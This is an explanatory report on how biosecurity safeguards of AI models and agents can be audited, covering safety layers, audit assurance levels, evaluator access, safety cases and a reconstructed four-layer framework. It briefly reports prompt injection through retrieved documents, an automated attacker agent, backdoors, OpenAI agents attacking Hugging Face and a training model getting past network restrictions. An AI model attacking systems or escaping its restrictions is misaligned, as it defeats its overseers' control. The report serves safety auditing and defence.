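# Auditing the biosecurity safeguards of AI agents: records, logs and tests across training, alignment and deployment

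## Safety layers, and what it means to audit them

Companies that develop large language models add safeguards to keep people from using them to make biological weapons. Some safeguards act on the training data, some on the model and some on the user's account. Much of what the public knows about how well they work comes from the companies themselves. An audit independently checks the companies' claims against evidence, including evidence that is not public. Whether an outsider can carry out an audit depends on the records a company keeps, the tests it permits and how much internal access it grants.

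### From training to deployment

A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text (the corpus) through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word well. In the process, the model learns much of what the text contains, including biology. Alignment training then makes the model more likely to give acceptable answers, which are sometimes refusals. In deployment, the developer serves the model to users through an app or a programming interface, with other software around it.

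A safety layer is one protection in this chain. Data filtering removes hazardous material from the corpus before the model can learn from it. Alignment training is also a layer because it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Once the model is in use, a runtime guard checks inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. A common kind is a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across a user's history, and access control determines who may use which version. Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail, shows the developer what to fix but does not directly stop misuse.

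Each of these layers has known weaknesses. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025), which proposes a framework of several layers, reports that benchmarks and audits consistently find no single layer sufficient. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, notes that further training can partly restore abilities that data filtering removed. It adds that a developer who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can no longer monitor its use, screen its outputs or withdraw access. The usual strategy is therefore defence in depth, in which one layer is supposed to catch what another misses.

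ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives an early example of such a stack. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* describes four components. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Automated monitors flagged conversations about biology and then judged whether the response was allowed. Software and human reviewers watched accounts and could suspend them or, in extreme cases, call the police. A further team patched weaknesses quickly. OpenAI sorted content into red, yellow and green. It blocked red requests, usually gave only general answers to yellow ones, and let green ones through. The design relied on OpenAI's own finding that misuse would take weeks or months of repeated questions, which would leave time to detect it.

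How much a developer relies on each layer also changes over a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during training, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies on monitoring and sandboxing (running the model in a sealed environment). As more people get access, alignment and controls on the whole system matter more. An auditor who looks only at the released product will therefore miss some of the protections, and perhaps some of the failures.

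### Why biology is the test case

Biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same facts serve both medicine and weapons. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report of September 2026, Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind says that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. A safeguard strict enough to stop every would-be attacker would also stop many researchers. Measuring a safeguard therefore requires counting both the harmful requests it lets through and the harmless ones it wrongly blocks.

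The possible harm is also very large, and nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone cause it. "You can't test biology end to end," Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND told the same newspaper, because that would mean watching someone build a weapon. Evaluators can let a model attack a dummy network to test its cybersecurity skills, but in biology they have to rely on substitutes such as written questions, simulated laboratories and harmless organisms.

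Those substitutes give conflicting results. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people in which access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. They also cite a 2026 study in which novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Neither result establishes how much help today's models give, because the laboratory study tested models that are now old and accuracy on computer-based tasks is weak evidence of skill at the bench. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists do not agree on the level of risk.

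Developers have responded by assuming the worse case. OpenAI ranks capabilities on a scale with upper levels called High and Critical. The GPT-5 system card, the document OpenAI published on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, defines High in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this, but applied the label as a precaution. It had already done the same for ChatGPT agent, and in July 2026 it treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High.

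OpenAI's newest models still carry the label. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, states that both models meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The card also contains a reassuring result, reproduced in Turner (2026), *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*: two experts in pandemic science tried an Astra variant without safeguards and found it weak at thinking up new biological threats. OpenAI withheld their specific findings, saying that publishing them could itself be dangerous. This is a fair reason, but it means the public cannot check the experts' conclusion.

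Anthropic sets separate thresholds for help with known weapons (CB-1) and with novel ones (CB-2). Its August *Risk Report* (2026) records a change to the threshold for novel weapons. According to The Irish Times, the company's leading model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that the company considers safer for those subjects.

### What changes with agents

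An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps and can call tools, run code or start other agents. According to OpenAI's 2025 system card, ChatGPT agent could operate a web browser, run code in a terminal and access a user's files through connectors to services such as Google Drive.

Suppose someone gives an agent a broad research goal. The agent searches the literature, pulls a file from a database, writes a script to process it and drafts an order to a supplier. Each of these tool calls could be part of ordinary laboratory work, and the agent may end by reporting only that the work is done. If the project was harmful, the evidence is in the sequence of calls, so a guard that inspects one call at a time can miss it, and so can an auditor who has only the final answers. The auditor needs an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which to reconstruct events and decisions.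 For an agent, that trail has to include the tool calls and their results.

The tools also change what the model will do. Chan and colleagues report that the software around a model can enable help that the model alone would have withheld, and that instructions hidden in a retrieved paper or database can redirect an agent. Passing a safety test on the model alone therefore doesn't show that the agent is safe, and they conclude that evaluators should test the agent together with all its tools.

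An agent might also take a dangerous path while pursuing a permitted goal, even if the user has no bad intent. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* makes this argument, but states that there is no public evidence of an agent starting a biological-weapons project by itself. The risk is prospective for now, but it matters for record-keeping because a log of only the user's requests would show nothing wrong.

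### Defences outside the model

An attacker with a perfect set of instructions still needs materials, equipment and time. In August 2026 RAND (2026) published a strategy of nine measures that takes in the whole route from intention to outbreak:

- Three measures make hazardous knowledge and capable AI tools harder to reach, for instance by building safeguards into open-source models and by vetting the users of sensitive systems.
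- One expands the screening of products and customers for biological precursors.
- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring the use of AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs across companies, agencies and governments.

RAND's strategy matches measures to types of attacker. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, but a well-funded group can work around barriers and may respond more to the odds of getting caught. The strategy therefore gives detection a large role, especially detection of patterns whose parts look harmless alone. No single company sees enough to detect these patterns for everyone.

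An audit of a developer can cover at most the measures on access and on monitoring and sharing. It does not cover the screening of DNA orders, the physical protection of materials and equipment, or disease surveillance. Chan and colleagues' table of responsibilities assigns DNA-synthesis companies the control point where a digital sequence becomes an order, and laboratories the one where a design becomes an experiment. Their September 2026 review found no binding system for verifying either synthesis or access to models. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline listed by Homeland Security News Wire. The wider defence may therefore fail even if a developer passes every check, or hold even if the developer does not.

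### Audit, evaluation, monitoring and transparency

People use these four words loosely, and a company can offer one where the listener expects another.

An evaluation tests a model or a safeguard on a fixed set of tasks at a given moment. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, gave GPT-6.2 Astra a virology troubleshooting test before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's score as about 61%, against 21.6% for human experts. The score excludes questions that the model refused, so it measures what the model knows but not what an ordinary user can get from it.

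Monitoring means continuing to check a system while it is in use, which matters because evaluation results go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so SecureBio now repeats its refusal benchmark, BioTIER, at regular intervals. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' results stayed about the same, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. Repeated testing is the closest an outsider can come to monitoring without seeing the developer's traffic.

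Transparency means publication. System cards are its main product, and a reader of one sees what the developer chose to print.

An audit may draw on all of this, but the auditor is independent and can also examine unpublished material. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports an example from November 2026. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI's outside assessors receive checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, and access to monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. They assess alignment, though, and the agreement does not cover biological safeguards as such.

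### Four questions for every layer

Auditability means that an outsider can check a stated protection through records, tests and access, without taking the developer's word for it. A layer is auditable to the extent that four questions have answers: what exactly the developer claims (for example, that "harmful biology requests are blocked"), what record would show that the claim is true, what test could refute it, and who has the access needed to check.

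As worded, the claim is too vague to test. It does not specify who is asking or which requests count as harmful. Under OpenAI's traffic-light scheme, for example, a model can give a general answer to a yellow request without breaching policy. The answer can also depend on the user. GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for vetted life-science organisations, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of hazardous knowledge, while Astra refused 29.2%. OpenAI changed what the model answers and restricted who may use it, without adding training data or fine-tuning. A testable claim would specify the model as served on a given date, the class of user, the category of request, the share of those requests blocked and the share of harmless requests blocked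 by mistake.

Developers may come to write such claims down more formally. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It treats a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, as a goal.

The auditor needs the written policy that defines "harmful", a record of which model and guard were live on the date in question, a list of accounts with exemptions, and the log of the guard's decisions. The log has to include requests that the guard let through, because blocked requests alone can show that the guard sometimes works but not what it missed.

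An auditor can test safeguards by sending harmful and harmless requests and counting the results, but the count can mislead if several layers are active at once. On a SecureBio benchmark that asks for help in getting round the screening of DNA orders, every GPT-6.2 Astra variant with full production safeguards refused every request. With the biological classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1%, although earlier pre-release models had refused everything in the same condition. The classifiers had been hiding a failure in the model's own training. SecureBio reported it, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with the classifiers off. The failure mattered because, as SecureBio notes, someone may get past a classifier and a developer may switch it off for trusted users.

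A member of the public with an ordinary account would have seen only the perfect score. SecureBio found the fault because OpenAI gave it a variant with one layer missing. Examining logs and training records requires deeper access still. How much confidence an audit can give depends heavily on the auditor's access, and a scale of AI Assurance Levels, proposed in January 2026, grades that confidence.

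The same questions apply to the other layers, with different answers:

| Layer | Typical claim | Record | Test | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The corpus held no hazardous material | Filter rules, removal counts, corpus version | Search the corpus; question the model on the missing topics | Corpus samples; a model without guards |
| Alignment training | The model itself refuses | Chain of versions from training data to served weights | Harmful and harmless requests with classifiers off | A special variant of the model |
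| Runtime guard | The guard stops what the model would answer | Log of all decisions, including permissions | The same requests with the guard on | Guard version and logs |
| Account monitoring | Staff catch sustained misuse | Alerts, reviews, action on accounts | A staged misuse attempt over many sessions | Case files; the developer's consent |
| Access control | Only vetted users get the less restricted model | Applications, decisions, withdrawals | Sample the approvals; submit a false application | Customer files |

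Account monitoring is probably the hardest of these to check from outside. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). The claim is specific enough to verify, but Anthropic holds the account records needed to do so, and outsiders cannot reproduce the case by prompting the model.

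## How much an audit can assure, and what access it needs

A report that finds no fault in a biology safeguard deserves more confidence if the auditor spent a year inside the company than if they spent three weeks sending prompts. The two reports may use the same words, so readers need a way to tell them apart. In January 2026, two groups of researchers proposed scales that would help. One grades how much confidence an audit can give, and the other grades what an evaluator gets to see.

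### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. Evaluation against standards matters because a company's commitments on biology may be too weak, even if it meets all of them. "Frontier" means general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best, and the proposal deals mainly with developers that keep their weights private.

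Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because a true finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens, all of which could affect a biology safeguard:

- The auditor tests the flagship product while a version for one customer runs with weaker guards.
- Staff relax a filter's threshold after the test.
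- A model refuses a request in a chat window but helps when an agent splits the same job into many tool calls.
- The public interface is secure but the stored weights are not, and a thief who copies the weights leaves the guards behind.

### The four assurance levels

AI Assurance Levels (AALs) tell a reader how far an auditor went in ruling out such errors, and what she took on trust.

AAL-1 gives limited assurance. Over a few weeks, or at most a few months, the auditor queries several versions of one system, reads the model's written-out reasoning and switches the safety classifiers on and off. She also gets a few internal documents and an overview of the safeguards. She relies on what the company tells her for most other things, including how it trained the model. She can conclude that she found no glaring problem in the time she had, but she may have missed an ability that takes unusual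 skill to draw out, or a gap between the written procedures and what staff do. SecureBio had roughly this kind of access when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers off.

An AAL-2 audit gives moderate assurance and takes months. The auditor sees some of the model's internal workings and can remove every safeguard. She reads samples of the training and testing logs, parts of the training data, and records of decisions and past incidents. She also interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the company's own tests, and checks that the model she examined is the one customers get. Most of her conclusion now comes from direct evidence, but she still assumes that the parts she sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her. She could report, for instance, that she reproduced the company's biology tests and that staff followed the release procedure.

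AAL-3, the high-assurance level, requires the lead auditor to stay for years. She has full access to every model, and she may examine any system or decision and read internal communications about safety. Automated monitoring runs throughout. Compute accounting, a tally of what the company's chips were used for, lets her conclude that no large training run went undisclosed. She relies on the monitoring working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

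For AAL-4, the very high assurance level, Brundage and colleagues borrow methods from arms-control treaty verification. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering and use tamper-evident logs across the whole infrastructure. The teams' conclusions, such as that nobody has fine-tuned a model for a forbidden capability, should hold even if the company is trying to cheat. The auditors still have to trust that nobody has invented a completely new way around the checks, and that the cryptography has no unknown flaw.

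Brundage and colleagues put the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the upper levels, and they call these loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of them work at organisations that carry out such assessments, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, so they know the work well but also have an interest in demand for it. For biology safeguards, AAL-2 looks like the more useful minimum because it is the lowest level at which the auditor reads many of the underlying records instead of descriptions of them.

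### Why the upper levels are not ready

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

The main difficulty is that an auditor at these levels has to know that nobody has left out anything important, and small omissions can matter a great deal. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. In biology, the worrying omission might be a single unrecorded copy of a model without its refusal training. Compute accounting can limit how much hidden training is possible, and rewards for whistleblowers give people who know of an omission a reason to report it, but neither proves that nothing is missing.

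Auditors also need information that companies have good reason to protect. The problem is worse in biology because the test questions and answer keys may themselves be hazardous. A company could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about private data without revealing the data, but these proofs still take too much computation for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried using sealed hardware to keep each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems outside production.

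Even complete information about a system goes out of date, so AAL-3 and AAL-4 need equipment that detects changes as they happen without leaking any other information.

### When a finding should lapse

An audit at any level describes a system that will soon change. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. A material change to any of these would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until someone reviews it. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they occur, and leave the model's day-to-day behaviour to automated monitoring.

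The obvious reasons to repeat an audit of a biology guard are new weights, a new guard version, a changed threshold, a rewritten policy and a longer list of exempt accounts. But SecureBio's repeated tests found a shift in one model's answers, and a change like that may occur without any of these. The field has no agreed rule for how large a change must be before it requires a new audit. A strict rule would prevent certificates from staying in force after they are no longer accurate, but it would also suspend them constantly.

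### What the evaluator gets to see

The other scale comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). It separates three things a company can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Model access can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the model's internal states. Information access covers the training data, the deployment settings, the company's own tests and the safeguards.

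Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, partly to interpret the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the Code promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Code doesn't say which access counts as which. Charnock and colleagues match them as follows:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code |
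|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including versions without refusal training or classifiers | Topics excluded from training; system prompt; design and measured performance of safety filters | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it and see word probabilities and classifier responses | Also tool settings and the methods behind internal tests | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter internal states, and test classifiers directly | Also dataset contents, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More innovative |

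Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and more at AL3. In practice they have often had much less. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The mapping is an interpretation based on public information about what companies provide. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people can read the Code differently, and they warn that best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

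The taxonomy's levels suit some biology safeguards better than others. An evaluator with AL1 access can test a guard and read its performance figures. Data filtering is much harder to check, because the evaluator learns little about the corpus's contents until AL3. As of January, no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more about training data than AL1 requires. None of the levels includes the log of a guard's decisions on real users' requests, probably because the taxonomy is for testing dangerous capabilities rather than auditing a service in use.

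More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. A complete description of the dataset won't reliably reveal a backdoor (a behaviour that only a secret cue triggers), and an audit team with only one week can make little use of a large set of documents.

AL1 and AAL-1 are easy to confuse, but AL1 describes access and AAL-1 describes confidence. The two groups also classify access differently. Brundage and colleagues include access to the model's raw scores for possible next words in their lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey-box access.

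The access that OpenAI agreed to give four outside assessors in November 2026 was mixed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Goodfire will analyse model internals. Both arrangements seem to go beyond earlier practice. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outside assessors more than 20 business days, or allowed them to do white-box testing of a closed model.

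The assessors' access to people is narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

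The arrangement looks closest to AAL-2 in length and technical access. However, the limits on interviews weaken it, because talking with staff is one of the main ways to learn that daily practice differs from the written procedure.

### The safety case

Access gives the auditor a great deal of material, and a safety case sets out the conclusion that material should support. The method comes from safety-critical industries, and in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie the conclusion to a given context. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a developer may release a system only to certain users or for certain tasks. The context therefore matters, because a case for giving a model to vetted scientists doesn't justify giving it to everyone.

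A safety case has a claim at the top, an argument that breaks the claim into steps, and evidence for each step. Suppose a developer makes this claim: "When ordinary users send biology requests that our policy forbids, our model with its guard on gives a harmful answer to at most 1%, and the guard wrongly blocks at most 5% of harmless requests." The figures are invented, but a short case for the claim might look like this:

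| Step in the argument | Record that supports it | Finding that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy separates forbidden requests from harmless ones | Dated policy with worked examples | Experts using the policy sort the same requests differently |
| Customers use the model and guard that the developer tested | Lineage record; deployment settings | A different version or threshold in service |
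| Every ordinary request passes through the guard | Routing settings; list of exempt accounts; counts of requests served and checked | More requests served than checked |
| Both error rates are within the limits | Test requests, raw answers and grades | Higher rates in an independent rerun |
| The test requests resemble real attempts | Method for writing them; red-team reports; samples from the guard's log | Real attempts of a kind missing from the test |
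| Staff catch people who keep trying | Alerts, review times and account decisions | Alerts that nobody reviewed |

Error rates are the easiest part to check. If the true rate of harmful answers were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who sees none in 300 tests can therefore be roughly 95% confident that the true rate is at most 1%, but only for requests like those in the test.

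A real attacker can also try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The case therefore needs a step about persistent users, even though its top-level claim is about single requests. The weakest step is probably the claim that tests resemble real attempts, because logs can show what past users tried, but no record can establish what a future attacker will do.

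The developer usually writes the case and picks the evidence, so a well-organised case may still be one-sided. At AAL-2, auditors verify most or all aspects of the case, and at AAL-3 they directly check everything material. Apollo's work at OpenAI is similar, although it concerns models that secretly work against their developers. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

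### OpenAI's account of its own reviews

OpenAI's September 2026 post on safety cases for training groups its early guidelines under technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

In its November post, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the post by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives more detail. During research, OpenAI keeps frontier training environments off the live internet and isolates them in several layers. Once a model enters internal use, employees can connect it to the internet, Slack and the company's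 code, so OpenAI concentrates on preventing it from getting round security limits or leaking data. OpenAI also says it can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

OpenAI adopted some of these measures after failures. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then rebuilt its research systems. In September a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI expects that requiring safety cases will slow releases but give it more confidence in going ahead, IT之家 reports.

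All of this is the developer's own description, and the reviewers are insiders. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

A review at each stage at least gives an outside auditor something to examine. The auditor could compare the date of each review with the date the model moved to the next stage, read the evidence the reviewers had, and see whether leadership overruled them. For biology, the review before external release matters most, because that is when customers first get the model. The September guidelines concern training runs, so even with a good safety case under them, an auditor would need largely other evidence to assess misuse by customers.

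### Should someone else run the guard?

The proposals so far leave the safeguards with the developer and have outsiders check them. *Biosecure-LLM Framework*, a 2026 conference paper by Palmer, Potter and colleagues, instead proposes that an independent body control the layer that enforces policy.

They also argue that when a model refuses because of its training, nobody can trace the refusal to a particular rule, and the same request may get a different response next time. A separate layer could apply the official control lists that regulators use, which name particular agents, materials and techniques, and record which rule it used.

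The rest of the argument is that a company controlling both the model and its limits is under constant commercial pressure to loosen the limits when they annoy customers. Palmer and colleagues draw a comparison with drug companies, which do not approve their own drugs.

The design places one software layer before the model and another after it. The input layer checks requests for attempts at manipulation and matches the organisms, materials and techniques they mention to categories from the control lists. A match alone does not block a request, because further rules try to distinguish scholarship from requests for working procedures. The output layer scores how specific and usable an answer is and replaces passages that score too high. With agents, it separates text from executable commands and holds the commands for human review. Because the software does not access the model's weights,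 it can work with different models.

Whenever the layer intervenes, it adds an entry to a log that can't be altered without detection. The entry records the model and policy versions, the rule that applied, and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the text. An outside reviewer can therefore confirm which rule the system used without reading anyone's conversation.

This would help auditors, but the log has two gaps. As Palmer and colleagues describe it, the log records interventions, so a harmful request that gets through leaves no entry. The hash also can't show whether the text deserved to be blocked; Palmer and colleagues assign that judgment to a designated safety officer. They propose tests with and without the layer but report no results, so nobody yet knows how much harm it would stop or how many scientists it would obstruct.

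An external rule engine has less context than the model, which has the whole conversation, the user's files and the results of earlier tool calls. A separate filter may receive only the latest message and miss a harmful pattern across several. Control lists have a related weakness, since they can't include an organism that nobody has made yet.

Palmer and colleagues describe their layers as stateless, meaning they keep no memory between requests. This strengthens the objection but does not make it decisive, because a stateless filter can still judge a whole conversation if the developer's system sends it the full text each time. The outside body would then process complete private conversations, and it would still miss a pattern spread over several sessions unless someone linked them. The model's extra context also creates a risk, since a document that helps it understand a request can contain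 instructions that manipulate it. A filter with fixed rules may be harder to manipulate.

Such a layer would probably work better as an addition to the model's own refusals and to account monitoring. It would handle listed biological agents and explicit procedures, where a traceable rule is most valuable, and leave cases that depend on context to the other layers.

The case for independent control is less complete than the case for separate software, because an outside body may not enforce the rules well even if enforcement can be separated from the model. Palmer and colleagues expect AI companies to have far more money and expertise than any early regulator, which is also a reason to doubt that the regulator could keep the filter up to date. If the same body wrote the rules, ran the filter and graded the results, someone else would need to audit it.

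### Does more access find more faults?

Brundage and colleagues draw on auditing in other industries, and Charnock and colleagues draw on published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts. These are reasonable grounds for expecting deeper access to help. Charnock and colleagues also cite studies in which white-box methods uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting alone had missed. But the researchers in those studies used models with public weights, and developing a method on such a model is different from auditing under a deadline and a contract.

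Neither group measured how often auditors with one level of access find a fault that auditors with a lower level miss. A team with every log and every version of the weights might overlook a weakened biology filter because it had too much to read, while a specialist with an ordinary account might notice it in an afternoon. An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret without knowing how often such audits catch a real fault. To measure this, someone has to plant a known fault, give several teams different access and record which teams find it. Researchers have begun to do this with alignment training.

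## A four-layer biosecurity framework checked from its own published figures

Measuring how often audits catch planted faults requires a willing developer and several teams. A reader can do a much smaller check with only a published paper, by rebuilding the counts behind its percentages and seeing which conclusions they support. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (Meng and Zhang, 2025) gives enough figures for this check and describes its framework as auditable. The framework combines data filtering, alignment training, runtime guards and automated red-teaming, which are most of the layers an audit would have to cover.

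This is a small academic study, one of 32 posters listed by *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025). The "agent" in the study's title is the software that runs the safeguards. That software protects Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small text assistant with 8 billion weights, which the study does not test as an agent with its own tools.

### The four modes

Mode 1 filters data. Meng and Zhang ran keyword lists over CORD-19, a large collection of coronavirus research articles, and the software redacted or removed any matching text. The workshop abstract of *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* describes three tiers of list. L1 is a short list of unambiguous risk terms, L2 is a human-curated list of biosafety terms, and L3 combines the curated lists.

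Mode 2 is alignment training. Each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen answer (such as a refusal) and a rejected answer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the model to prefer the chosen one by minimising this loss:

L = −E[ log σ( β · [ log( πθ(y⁺|x) / πref(y⁺|x) ) − log( πθ(y⁻|x) / πref(y⁻|x) ) ] ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. πθ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and πref is the probability from a fixed reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β (0.1 by default in this study) scales the comparison, and E is the average over all examples.

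If training starts from the reference model, the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then multiplies the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's by ten, the loss for that example falls to about 0.58. Because the loss depends on this ratio, it also falls when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. A falling loss in a training log therefore doesn't show that the model now refuses, so someone has to test whether it does.

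Meng and Zhang made the training cheaper with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

A and B are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α sets the size of the correction. For example, with r = 8, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The paper does not give its values for r or α. A developer can store the correction in a separate file, so an auditor has to check that the deployed model includes it.

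Mode 3 puts one guard before the model and another after it. If x is the user's request, M the model and ŷ what the user finally sees, then:

ŷ = Gpost( M( Gpre(x) ) )

Each guard can combine five checks in a fixed order of priority. It looks for a match with known pathogen sequences, then for any long DNA or protein sequence, then for text close in meaning to hazardous material, then for near-matches in spelling, and finally for exact keywords. The highest-priority check that fires supplies the reason for the block. If none fires, the guard lets the text through, possibly with a warning.

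Meng and Zhang say this order makes the guard more robust to reworded prompts. But in their formula, any one check is enough to block a request, so the order can change only the reason the guard reports. An auditor would want all five results, because a log that keeps only that reason can't show which other checks would also have caught the request.

In Mode 4, a separate attacker agent writes prompts, checks the results and mutates the prompts for another round. Each successful attack becomes a new rule or threshold for the guards and a new example for alignment training. This is a sensible way to improve a system, but blocking an attack already in the training data is weak evidence that the system would block a new one. The paper does not state whether the final test excluded attacks used in training.

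### What the study measured

For the guard, a "positive" is a harmful prompt. A true positive (TP) is a harmful prompt that the guard blocks, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a safe prompt that the guard blocks, and a true negative (TN) is one that it allows. The main measures are:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of blocked prompts that are harmful.
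- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful prompts that the guard blocks.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe prompts that the guard blocks.
- Attack success rate = harmful prompts that get through the guards and the model / all harmful prompts.

Attack success rate measures the whole system, while the other three metrics measure the guard. Meng and Zhang also use F1, which combines precision and recall in one score.

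They tested the guard on 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts. With so few, the published rates fix the counts exactly, and the counts supply the figures for L1 that the text leaves out:

| Tier | CORD-19 removed | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.46% | 13 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0.929 | 0.433 | 0.033 |
| L2 | 20.87% | 18 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.067 |
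| L3 | 70.40% | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 0.629 | 0.733 | 0.433 |

The main result is for alignment training, where attack success fell from 59.7% to 3.0% on what Meng and Zhang call an expanded adversarial set, below their target of 5%. On a set of 60 prompts, attack success fell from 30% to 10%, and the share of safe prompts that got an acceptable answer rose from 70% to 90%.

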